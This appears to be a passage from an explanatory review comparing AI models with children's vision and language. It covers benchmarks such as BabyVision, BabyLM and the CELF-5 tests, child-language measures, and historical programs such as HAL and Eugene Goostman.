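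The team tested this idea in two ways, but neither result was conclusive. First, they trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles, using a method that rewards correct final answers and encourages longer written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score on tracking lines and paths fell from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if extra words help least with things that are hard to describe.

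Second, they gave 280 of the questions to three image generators, which had to draw the answer onto the picture. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped. The best generator got 18.3 per cent right, and none solved a maze. But image generators are different systems from the chat models and have their own weaknesses, so their failure doesn't rule out a verbal bottleneck in chat models.

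A more direct method is to look inside a model and find where the information disappears. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, does this with the image encoder of Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder divides a picture into squares 32 pixels wide and turns each into one list of numbers, called a token. These tokens don't preserve very fine patterns. Two sets of narrow stripes, the same except that light and dark were swapped, were easy to distinguish at the first stage of processing but produced almost identical tokens at the last.

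One photograph in the study shows a shoe with four white stripes. The model counted three, but it counted four when given the same photograph enlarged four times, although the enlargement contained no new information. Its mistake was therefore mostly in seeing the stripes. It may also have filled in a blurred detail from memory, since shoes from one famous brand have three stripes.

In another experiment, the team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens long and asked the model how many there were. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27 per cent of the time with ten, and never with more than ten. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same tokens gave the correct number every time. The encoder had passed on the information, but the rest of the model did not use it. Like the probes on video models, the classifier was trained on labelled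 examples, so its success shows that the count could be recovered from the tokens, not that the model had computed it.

The two experiments suggest that models fail some puzzles because they can't see what is in the picture, and others because they can't say what they see. The same model can also succeed or fail depending on the size of the picture, which makes it harder to believe that the models entirely lack some basic visual ability.

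### How scores rose during 2026

BabyVision scores rose quickly, especially when models could run code. Such models can write a short program to crop the picture, enlarge part of it or measure it, then look at the result before answering.

The table below gives Chen and colleagues' January figure, then scores from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* (February), Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* (April), Kimi's (2026) announcement of Kimi K3 (July) and the description of Qwen3.8-27B by Alibaba's Qwen model team (August). A dash means the page gives no score.

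| Published in 2026 | Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | – |
| February | Qwen3.5 | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| April | Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

In about six months, the best score with code rose to within four points of the adults' 94.1 per cent. Part of the rise reflects greater skill in using the tools. Code raised Kimi K2.5's score by only 4 points, from 36.5 to 40.5 per cent. Its successor, K2.6, was hardly better without code but gained almost 29 points with it.

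Scores without code also rose. Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled the 28.9 per cent scored by Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size. Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, so a large improvement was evidently possible without a radically new design, although Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might require new architectures that keep visual information intact throughout the reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles, which helped even the small model that Chen and colleagues trained.

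Nobody can convert these scores into ages, because the six-year-olds took only the 20 questions. A score of 65.7 per cent on the full test might be above or below what a typical six-year-old would get.

### What a gain from code shows

Whether a score obtained with code refutes the original claim depends on what the code does. Enlarging the whole picture, as with the striped shoe, adds no new information, much like giving a short-sighted child glasses before a reading test. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier failure came from a task demand and did not show that it was unable to count stripes.

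Cropping is more demanding because the model has to decide where to look, but the comparison with children still seems fair, since they move their eyes and lean in. The model must also work out where the enlarged piece belongs in the whole picture, which children hardly have to do. The AllSpark Team measured this difficulty on 50 BabyVision pictures by cropping around small patches and using the encoder's tokens to match each patch to its place in the original. The share matched correctly fell from 100 to 28 per cent as the crop shrank to an eighth of the picture's width.

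A model can also write a program that solves the puzzle outright. For a maze, the program can label each white pixel connected to the entrance until it reaches the exit. To find two identical figures, it can subtract one from another and check whether anything is left. The model deserves credit for recognising the puzzle and choosing a method that works, and somebody who needs the maze solved will not care how it was done. But success at programming is little evidence of whether the model can follow a line as a three-year-old does.

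The published scores do not separate these uses, but enlargement alone probably explains only a small part of the gains. The AllSpark Team's method of resizing pictures raised four models' average scores across 29 visual benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.7 points, far less than the 29 points Kimi K2.6 gained on BabyVision by using code. The comparison is loose because most of those benchmarks need less fine detail than a maze. Running BabyVision with no tools, with only cropping and enlarging, and with unrestricted code would better show how much enlargement contributes.

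The claim that models "still lack fundamental visual primitives" is now too strong for systems that can run code, and probably was even in January. Without tools, though, the best model in the table still gets about a third of the puzzles wrong, while adults get about one in seventeen wrong.

### Turning a toddler's test into a model's test

The DevCV Toolbox started from an established test for children, whereas BabyVision collected puzzles first and then looked for children to compare with. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned that test, the NIH Baby Toolbox, as a standard assessment for children up to 42 months old. It was released in February 2025. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted all of the test's vision-related measures into ten tasks for vision-language models.

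They say that they made minimal changes, but the tasks needed quite a few:

| Measure and age | What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening, 6–24 months | Looks at one of two cartoon objects when a voice names it, while a camera tracks the eyes | Chooses between two pictures in a multiple-choice question |
| Picture vocabulary, from 25 months | Touches one of four drawings on a tablet | Chooses one of four pictures cut from video |
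| Visual delayed response, 22–42 months | Watches a creature go behind one of two screens, waits, then taps the right screen | Gets frames of an object leaving the picture and answers where it went |
| Who has more, 25–42 months | Picks the picture with more shapes | Compares pictures of everyday objects or whole scenes |

Wang and colleagues replaced the cartoons with images from SAYCam, the head-camera videos, because they wanted to test models trained on those videos. They also expanded each measure from a handful of items to hundreds or thousands. The largest change is to the looking-while-listening task, which uses an eye tracker so that a six-month-old only has to glance at the right object. The new version adds back the demands this avoided, because the model has to understand a written question, compare two labelled options and produce the label of one.

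Some tasks also became harder for people. On visual delayed response, adults scored 98.2 per cent when there were two possible answers, but 63.6 per cent on a version where a guess had a one-in-eight chance of being right. GPT-5 scored 62.9 per cent on the harder version. Since adults got about a third of the answers wrong, that version no longer tests what a two-year-old can do.

Across the main tasks, adults averaged 93.0 per cent, GPT-5 87.6 and random guessing 31.8. GPT-5's clearest weakness was counting up to 12 objects, where it scored 69.1 per cent and adults 99.1.

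Wang and colleagues also trained a small "baby model" from scratch on SAYCam's images and the speech of the children's caregivers. It averaged 63.9 per cent and beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, at counting, but only after the team had also trained it on about 113,000 practice examples of the tasks. Before that it could not answer test questions, so its scores are not clear evidence that a child's experience is enough to learn from. It scored 96.4 per cent at matching objects by the direction they faced, a task it had been trained on, but only 32.4 per cent on picture vocabulary, where guessing would give 25.

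As a test, the team had left two tasks out of the practice examples. On both, the baby model did little better than guessing, although each closely resembled a task it had practised. One was looking while listening, the measure for the youngest children. So practice removed the demand of answering in the required format, but it also taught the model the particular tasks, which seems to account for much of its score. On versions of the tasks made from adults' head-camera videos, the model averaged 41.1 per cent.

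The NIH Baby Toolbox has norms for how children of each age typically score, but these apply to tests that use cartoons, taps and glances, so they don't carry over to multiple-choice questions about video frames. Wang and colleagues have begun giving their own versions of the tests to children and expect this to take a couple of years.

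## What child-level language competence is and how it is measured

Asking a model in words whether a hidden cup is still there tests both its language and its understanding that hidden objects still exist. Testing the two together is mostly not a problem when the goal is to measure language. But a three-year-old's language includes several abilities that develop at different speeds, and a machine can be far ahead of a three-year-old in one and behind in another.

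### Vocabulary, grammar and pragmatics

A child understands more words than it says. A one-year-old who says three words may understand fifty or more.

Grammar covers how words change form and combine. A child who says "two dogs" has added the plural ending, and one who can tell "the dog chases the boy" from "the boy chases the dog" understands word order.

Pragmatics is the use of language with other people. In conversation it includes relevance, turn-taking and repair. If a father asks "Where's your coat?", "In the car" is a relevant answer, while "Coats are warm" is grammatical but doesn't answer the question. Turn-taking means waiting for the other person to finish before replying, then giving them a chance to respond. Repair means fixing a misunderstanding, as when a child says "want dat", the father says "What?" and the child tries "want juice".

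### Checklists, pictures and sentence length

The best-known measures of early vocabulary are the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories (CDI), checklists that parents fill in. The form for 8 to 18 months lists about 400 words, and the parent marks whether the child only understands each word or also says it. The form for 16 to 30 months lists 680 words, and the parent marks only the ones the child says, because by then few parents can keep track of everything a child understands. Parents hear far more of a child's speech than any researcher could, but their reports of what the child understands are partly guesswork.

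The checklist is more useful for testing models that learn from sound than chat models, which would know every word. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes a test that presents a model that learns from sound with isolated words, taken from the 89 words on the CDI's English short forms.

Picture-choice tests measure understanding directly. In the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, the examiner says a word and the child points to one of four pictures. The words get harder, and the examiner stops after a run of mistakes. Some newer tests use item-response scoring, which puts children's ability and the difficulty of the questions on a single scale. The same format can test grammar, for example by asking the child to choose between pictures of a dog chasing a boy and a boy chasing a dog.

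When children are too young to point reliably, researchers measure how quickly and accurately the children look at the picture a speaker names. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank and Zettersten, 2026) combines data from many such studies. Word recognition improved continuously from infancy to age five and was closely tied to early vocabulary. Saying only that a two-year-old knows a word is therefore rather crude, because the child may still be slow to recognise it.

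The usual measure of early grammar is mean length of utterance (MLU), the average number of morphemes per utterance in a sample of a child's speech. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that has a meaning or a grammatical function, so "dogs" has two, "dog" and "-s".

MLU = number of morphemes ÷ number of utterances

Suppose a child says five things:

| Utterance | Words | Morphemes |
|---|---|---|
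| More milk | 2 | 2 |
| Doggie running | 2 | 3 (doggie, run, -ing) |
| Mummy's shoes | 2 | 4 (Mummy, -'s, shoe, -s) |
| He went | 2 | 2 |
| No | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **12** |

The MLU is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 morphemes, or 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 if we count words. Under the psychologist Roger Brown's rules, "doggie" and "went" count as one morpheme each because a child probably learns them whole. Real samples usually have 50 or 100 utterances.

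The norms below are rough figures for children learning English:

| Age | Words the child says | MLU (morphemes) | In conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The first few | – | Trades sounds and gestures with a partner |
| 18 months | 50 to 100 | 1.3 | Answers simple questions with a word or a gesture |
| 24 months | About 300 | 1.9 | Often repeats itself if a listener says "What?" |
| 30 months | 500 to 600 | 2.5 | Keeps to a topic for a few turns |
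| 4 years | Over 1,000 | 4.4 | Speaks more simply to a younger child |

Children's vocabularies vary so widely that a two-year-old who says 100 words and one who says 500 can both be developing normally. Scientific American reports that most two-year-olds understand about 300 words, which is probably too low, since the typical two-year-old already says about that many.

MLU becomes less informative above about four, because the length of an older child's sentences depends more on what the child wants to say. It means almost nothing for a chat model, which can write sentences of thirty words or imitate a toddler if a user asks. A toddler speaks in two-word sentences because longer ones are still too hard. The measure suits programs meant to learn to talk step by step, such as HAL, whose developers aimed first at the conversation of a fifteen-month-old.

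### Performing like a child and learning like one

As with infant-level cognition, a claim that a machine has the language of a four-year-old may be about its test performance or about the amount and kind of experience it learned from. Chat models easily surpass four-year-olds in vocabulary and grammar, but they have read many thousands of times as many words as a four-year-old has heard.

A model's training text can also resemble a child's experience in kind but far exceed it in amount. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text to leave only what American elementary schools teach, up to about age 11, and trained models on 88 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. It would take a child thousands of years to hear that much text. Making the models bigger, training them further or giving them examples improved their performance on what the curriculum covers,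 but hardly at all on anything beyond it.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, invites researchers to train the best language model they can on roughly the number of words a child hears. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites estimates that children have heard about 50 million words by age five, when their grammar is already much like an adult's.

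| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| BabyLM Strict-Small model | 10 million |
| Child, by age five | About 50 million |
| BabyLM Strict model | 100 million |
| Chinchilla, a large model of 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Current large models | Typically trillions |

The figure for Chinchilla comes from the BabyLM website. A child who hears ten million words a year would need 140,000 years to hear as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

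The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual adults agree with the official answers on nearly 90 per cent of pairs, and the combined judgement of 20 adults matches those answers on 96 per cent.

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, and training on 100 million raised that to only 86 per cent. These were the best results in Bazin and colleagues' review. So a model can learn most of what BLiMP tests from fewer words than a two-year-old has heard.

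In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added tests of whether models resemble people to the existing tests of accuracy, and used GPT-BERT as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most accurate entry in the Strict track averaged 58.4 across the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of GPT-BERT. The Strict-Small winner scored 58.3, slightly above the 57.3 of its baselines.

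One of the new tests asks a model to choose the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed", so it can't rely on verbs it has memorised. The test scores the model's preferences by how well they match people's. BLiMP scores rose throughout training, but scores on invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words before rising. A child hears that many words between about one and five years of age, and many children can put endings on invented words by about five.

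Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 edition added a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. It also dropped the separate tracks for learning from pictures and from a teacher model, which had attracted few strong entries. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the highest BLiMP score in any of the three languages in early May was 80.75 per cent, from a Strict entry tested in English. The models' knowledge of the world is still much weaker than their grammar. The model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) led the Strict track on EWoK, a test of basic facts about things and people, with 59.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

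The entries also tend not to learn words in the order children do. To test this, the organisers track how well a model predicts each word during training and treat the point of greatest improvement as the word's age of acquisition. They then compare the resulting order with children's CDI records. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, one new model's order had no reliable relation to children's, and the baseline had a weak tendency to learn later the words that children learn earlier.

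### How child-like is the training?

Only the number of words in these budgets is child-like, and even that depends on whether repetition is counted. A Strict model may train on its 100 million words about ten times, for a total of about a billion. Choshen and colleagues allow this, arguing that people remember what they have heard and may keep learning from it, but they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers have not justified treating ten passes over a text as a stand-in for memory.

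The training text is a mixture. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) counts only 39 per cent of the first edition's corpus as plausible input for a child. In 2026, about 28 per cent of the supplied 100 million words came from conversations with children, and the rest included children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Teams can also use their own text. Two-thirds of GPT-BERT's training text was educational web pages and machine-written articles, and only about a tenth was speech to children. The 2025 Strict-Small winner used no speech to children.

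Making the training text more like what children hear does not reliably help. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, a small model got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another, a mixture closer to what children hear worked better than Wikipedia. They think the lack of a clear effect suggests that the models learn differently from children. That may be so, but perhaps both kinds of text contain enough ordinary grammar for BLiMP, in which case the scores wouldn't show which kind would suit a child better.

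The dispute behind BabyLM is whether children need innate knowledge of grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear fits many possible grammars, yet they all settle on similar ones, so something innate must limit the choice. His supporters often cite how children form questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children instead act as if they know that the "is" of the main clause must move, although they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule.

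Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues reply that the results do not refute Chomsky, whose argument is about rarer constructions. On PoSH-Bench, which tests those constructions, a small model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, and such models barely beat chance at forming questions with any amount of training text up to 100 million words. The two conclusions are compatible because BLiMP mostly tests common grammar. Bazin and colleagues also say that the models' failures do not show that innate grammar is necessary. A different learning method might succeed with the same text.

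Models are further behind in pragmatics. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study of whether BabyLM models can detect replies that break the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, such as being truthful, relevant and no wordier than necessary. Models improved with more training text, but those trained on 100 million words still performed well below children.

### Learning from one child's recordings

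BabyLM models learn only from text, while a child who learns "ball" usually has a ball in view. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of the SAYCam recordings from one child, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different representations to frames and words that did not occur together. If "ball" is said more often when a ball is in view than when one isn't, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar representations.

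As in the Peabody, the network was given a word and had to pick the matching picture from four. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that it succeeded 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The recordings covered only about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child*.

Vong and colleagues showed that general-purpose learning can connect some words to things using part of a real child's experience. Scientific American went further and reported that picking up word meanings quickly does not require built-in assumptions. The study does not establish this for children, because the network had help that the child, Sam, lacked. It received transcripts, so it never had to find where one word ends and the next begins in a stream of sound. It also learned from a small set of common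 objects, many of them seen repeatedly. The SAYCam "baby model" of Wang and colleagues did little better than guessing on a broader picture-vocabulary test.

Later work trained models on sound. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), a team led by Uri Hasson at Princeton University used recordings made in children's homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of the children's first thousand days. The team trained a separate model for each of eight children. Each model started with no knowledge of language and was trained only on that child's recordings, day by day in the original order. One part of the model cut the sound into pieces 20 milliseconds long, and another learned to predict the next piece. At the end of each simulated day, the team trained the model on that day's recordings again to imitate the way sleep strengthens memories.

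According to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report on the published study, the models took about a year of simulated time to learn the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children. Models that heard only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. Models without the nightly repetition also learned words poorly, even when they heard plenty of speech each day.

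These results give some support to the BabyLM organisers' position on repetition, although going over each day's speech at night is not the same as reading a whole corpus ten times. They also show that the density of the recordings can matter a lot, since two hours a week may miss most of the repetitions that a child learns from. But a vocabulary learned from sound alone presumably consists of familiar sound patterns, so a model can recognise "ball" in a sentence without having learned what a ball looks like. Sam's network, by contrast, had pictures for its words but did not have to recognise the words by ear.

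Text models may not match children's pace of word learning either. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children benefit increasingly from further experience with words, while language models do not.

### Giving models children's tests

DevBench, published by Alvin Tan and colleagues in 2024, tests how closely vision-language models perform like children. Its seven tasks cover words, grammar and meaning, and several involve choosing a picture. It compares the models' answers, wrong as well as right, with those of children and adults. For example, if children who don't know "squirrel" mostly point to the rabbit, a model that picks the tree is wrong in a different way from the children.

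Models that got more answers right also had a pattern of answers more like people's. The answers of one model, OpenCLIP, became more like adults' during training, but the model may not have gone through the same stages as a child. The 2025 BabyLM Challenge used DevBench in its track for text and pictures, but the track received only one model, which did worse than the organisers' own.

*HumBEL* (Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani, 2024) used the CELF-5, a clinical test that speech-language pathologists give to people aged 5 to 21. A licensed pathologist scored the answers. The study mainly tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, and gave some parts of the test to an early version of ChatGPT. Both models are very old by the standards of late 2026.

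The CELF-5 turns scores into age equivalents, the ages at which the typical child earns the same score. The ranges for InstructGPT come from three ways of wording the questions:

| Part of the test | Task | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes | Pick the two words that go together best | 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months | 14 years 7 months |
| Word classes, with no early stop | The same, but answering every question | 7 years 5 months to 8 years 10 months | 14 years 7 months |
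| Formulated sentences | Make a sentence from given words | 12 years 7 months to over 21 | – |
| Recalling sentences | Repeat a sentence | Over 21 | – |
| Pragmatics profile | Show appropriate social use of language | Under 3 | Under 3 |

The spread from under 3 to over 21 would be extraordinary in a person, and it arises partly because the test was made for people. Repeating a long sentence is hard for a child, who has to remember its words and grammar, but a language model can copy the sentence from its input.

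The two results for word classes show another problem. The examiner normally stops after four wrong answers in a row, assuming that someone who misses the easy questions will miss the harder ones. InstructGPT missed pairs as easy as "shirt" and "jacket", then got some much harder words right. Without the early stop, its age equivalent rose by roughly two to four years, depending on the wording. The stopping rule saves time with children because they find the questions hard in roughly the same order, but InstructGPT's errors did not follow that order.

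Some of InstructGPT's mistakes were also debatable. In one example, adapted from the real test, the words were "car", "water", "stroller" and "boat". The model chose "car" and "boat" because both are means of transport, while the expected answer was "boat" and "water". But the pathologist judged its explanations on this part of the test to be wrong or irrelevant more than 59 per cent of the time.

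The pragmatics result also mixes the programs' ability with the limits of text. InstructGPT ignored context, misunderstood its task and gave too much information. ChatGPT avoided giving opinions when asked and did not start topics or ask questions. But the profile also includes gestures and other signals that a text program cannot use. When Sicilia and colleagues removed those items, InstructGPT's score rose from 39 to 48 per cent and ChatGPT's from 45 to 60. The "under 3" result is therefore partly due to the programs' inability to use these signals, and no age norms exist for the shortened version.

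Sicilia and colleagues warn against reading the results as the model's mental age, and suggest that future tests compare a model with children of a single age. The variation between parts of the test is the most useful result, because someone in 2024 could have learned from it to trust the model more with repeating information than with judging what a listener needs. It is weak evidence about current chat models, which the study did not include.

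### Whether child-scale text also teaches reasoning

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) tests whether models trained on about as many words as a four-year-old might have heard, 40 million, acquire the reasoning that young children show. The benchmark turns 19 classic experiments into multiple-choice questions on topics including false beliefs, cause and effect, and analogies. Dhole had GPT-5.2 write one question for each experiment and ten variations on it, checked them by hand, and gave all 209 to two BabyLM baselines. The option a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

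The model trained on 10 million words got 52 per cent right and the one trained on 100 million got 54 per cent, a difference of three questions. Individual tasks changed much more:

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause and effect | 64% | 100% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 18% | 64% |
| Working out which thing causes which | 82% | 18% |
| Whether moving objects changes their number | 100% | 55% |
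| False belief: where someone will look for a moved object | 36% | 64% |

Dhole describes the results as uneven but better than a complete failure, with gains from more text on some causal tasks and fragile performance on beliefs. Even this may be generous, because most of the 38 scores are in the range that guessing would usually produce. On questions with two options, guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and someone who guessed at 11 separate questions would score between 27 and 73 per cent about nine times in ten. The scores outside this range are almost evenly split between very high and very low, as we would expect if a model tended to choose a certain kind of wording. The 11 questions on a task are variations on one original, so such a tendency could make nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

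No children answered these written questions. In the original experiments, they watched dolls, handled blocks or saw a machine light up. Dhole describes the models' training text, the BabyLM corpus, as child-directed speech, but most of it is other material. The results give no good evidence that training on a child-scale amount of text teaches a model to reason like a child, but a model this small may also have failed to understand some of the questions.

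### How the language standard differs from infant-level cognition

| | Infant-level cognition | Child-level language competence |
|---|---|---|
| **What it concerns** | What objects, places and agents will do | Words, sentences and their use with other people |
| **What a child has to do** | Look, or later reach | Point, speak or answer, unless a parent reports |
| **What researchers take from a machine** | Usually prediction error | The probability of a sentence, a choice or a written answer |
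| **What a child's result allows** | A conclusion about a group of babies | A comparison of one child with others of the same age |

The last difference matters for claims about a machine's "age". A picture-vocabulary test has norms from large numbers of children, so an examiner can say that a child scored like a typical four-year-old. Infants' looking times vary too much to score individual babies this way, so a claim that a model has the object permanence of a five-month-old is not based on a scale of individual babies' scores.

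Children reliably develop a basic understanding of objects before they learn to talk. Five-month-olds expect hidden objects to stay where they are long before they say a word, and they later learn "cup" as a name for something they can already follow with their eyes. Some older children have serious difficulty with grammar even though their understanding of objects and people is typical for their age.

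Machines can have infant-level cognition without child-level language, or the reverse. V-JEPA 2 often detects a break in an object's path, but it has no words. HBToM predicts which object a cartoon shape will go to but could not name the shape. GPT-BERT comes close to adults on BLiMP and has never received a picture. It can score "The cups are on the table" higher than "The cups is on the table" without having any expectation about what happens to a cup when someone puts a box in front of it.

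## Conversation tests, from a fifteen-month-old's level to an adult's

A conversational benchmark is a test in which people judge a machine by its part in a dialogue. Conversation requires vocabulary, grammar and pragmatics at once, and the questions can be about anything, so these benchmarks are closer to everyday language use than a word list or a set of sentence pairs. But their results also depend much more on who the judges are and what they expect.

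### How HAL learned to talk

Around 2000 an Israeli company, Artificial Intelligence NV (Ai), tried to take a program from babbling to adult conversation, much as Turing had proposed. It named the program HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, trained it, and Jason Hutchens worked on its learning algorithms. They took their milestones from research on children's language, starting with conversation at the level of a 15-month-old and then an 18-month-old.

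HAL started with no words or grammar, according to Treister-Goren and Hutchens, in *Creating AI*. It received a stream of typed characters from its trainer and typed characters back. Two statistical models worked together to choose what it typed:

- **A model of language** estimated which symbol was likely to come next, given what had come before.
- **A model of reward** estimated which outputs the trainer was likely to approve.

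With only the first model, HAL would have produced strings that looked like its trainer's typing but had little to do with the conversation. The second model made HAL more likely to give replies that had earned approval in similar situations.

HAL found words by joining symbols that often occurred together. For example, it might join "b" and "a" into "ba", join "l" and "l" into "ll", and then join those two into "ball", which it could then treat as a single symbol. It also grouped symbols that appeared in similar contexts. If "ball" and "dolly" both often followed "give me the", HAL could put them in one class and apply what it had learned about one to the other. Each chunk or class had exactly two parts, so HAL could easily undo a mistaken one. This way it could learn about six words from one page of dialogue without being told that words existed.

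The trainer corrected HAL by editing its replies. If HAL typed "bado" when the trainer wanted "ball", she would delete "do" and type "ll". HAL would receive a reward for "ba", a punishment where the reply went wrong, and "ll" as an example of what to do instead. This gives much more information than Turing's pleasure and pain signals, because it shows HAL where the mistake was and how to fix it.

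Treister-Goren and Hutchens based this training on behaviourism, which explains language as a habit shaped by its consequences. They rejected Chomsky's view that children need innate grammar. HAL's progress could not settle that dispute, because HAL learned differently from children, who hear speech and don't have an adult editing their sentences letter by letter.

### The fifteen-month verdict

To find out whether HAL had reached its first milestone, the company gave a psycholinguist an unedited transcript of HAL talking with its trainer. She concluded that HAL conversed like a 15-month-old. It used about ten words, including "mommy", "ball", "juice" and "byebye", and seemed to understand about 60. Its mean length of utterance was 1.5.

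These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The count of 60 comes from the trainer's side of the conversation, where she used at least 60 words and HAL gave relevant replies. When the trainer typed "give me the ball", HAL typed "ball", and when she typed "give bunny the ball", it typed "bunny". A program could have given both answers by repeating one familiar noun from each sentence, without understanding either request. An observer could test a real child's understanding by checking whether the child gave the bunny the ball.

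HAL's MLU of 1.5 is also oddly high for a ten-word vocabulary. By the rough norms for English, it is typical of a child between 18 and 24 months. HAL mixed babbling with words, as in "all all ball", and counting the babble may have raised the average.

The psycholinguist also explained one of HAL's errors by how words sound, which cannot be right because HAL never heard any. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it answered "block". The psycholinguist said the two words sound similar to a small child, who hardly notices the "l". But "block" was one of HAL's ten words and "book" was not, so HAL may have started with the right letter and continued with a word it knew.

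Treister-Goren and Hutchens call her "unsuspecting", but they also say she had learned that HAL was a program, and they don't say when. If she found out only after placing HAL at 15 months, she had no reason to look for signs of a machine. If she knew earlier, she was rating a program's language rather than trying to tell it from a child's. Either way, she did not have to choose between HAL and a real child, so the evaluation was not an imitation game.

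She also only read the conversation, though this may matter less than one would expect. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 students read transcripts of conversations in which other students had questioned either a person or a machine. The readers correctly identified which it was 60 per cent of the time and the questioners 64 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But a reader can only use the evidence that someone else's questions have produced, and those questioners were trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine, whereas HAL's trainer was trying to help HAL talk.

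A transcript of HAL at the 18-month level shows how much the trainer could contribute. She asked whether HAL wanted to take a book, and HAL typed "juice mommy". She replied that they would take some juice as well, which made an irrelevant answer look like a request. Parents do this all the time, so it is a reasonable way to teach, but it makes the conversation a poor test because part of its coherence comes from the adult. Treister-Goren and Hutchens were especially pleased when HAL said "monkeys eat bananas" during a talk about packing bananas. HAL had kept the phrase from an earlier conversation about the zoo, so it could bring back a relevant phrase, but this doesn't show that it could make up a new one.

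A better evaluation would have mixed HAL's transcripts with typed-up conversations of real 15-month-olds and with the output of a simple program that repeats nouns. If experts rated all three the same, their verdict would be weak evidence of HAL's ability. It would be much stronger evidence if they could pick out the noun-repeater but not HAL.

### What became of HAL

News reports and publicity made the result sound more impressive than it was. *Computer babbles like a baby* (Chen, 2001), a BBC report, said that HAL had "fooled experts" into thinking it was human. Publicity quoted in the online discussion *Re: Turing Test question* described an "Infant Turing Test" in which users could not tell whether they were interacting with a human or a computer. For the 15-month milestone, however, Treister-Goren and Hutchens describe one expert reading a transcript.

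Jack Dunietz, the company's president, told Chen that computers would converse naturally with people within ten years. He expected programs like HAL to be part of daily life by 2010, running switchboards and managing schedules by voice. The company intended to bring HAL itself up to an adult's level. Hutchens left in 2001, and by the end of 2010 no computer could hold an open-ended adult conversation.

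Programs that can do this appeared in the 2020s. They work roughly like HAL. They predict the next piece of text, many build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining common pairs of symbols, and developers use people's preferences to train them to give better replies. But they learned mainly from an enormous amount of text written by and for adults, and developers did not have to bring them to the level of an 18-month-old first.

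### Why a child is easier to imitate

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language and convinced about a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The organisers set the pass mark at 30 per cent because Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a prediction and not part of the test.

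The boy's age and nationality made the chatbot's failures easier to excuse. Suppose a judge asks about something most adults know and gets a vague joke in reply. If the machine would reply like this half the time and an adult only 5 per cent of the time, the reply multiplies the odds that the judge is talking to a machine by ten. A 13-year-old struggling with English might do it 25 per cent of the time, in which case the odds only double. After three such replies, the judge's odds have risen a thousandfold if the witness claims to be an adult, but only eightfold if he claims to be the boy. (The percentages are invented.)

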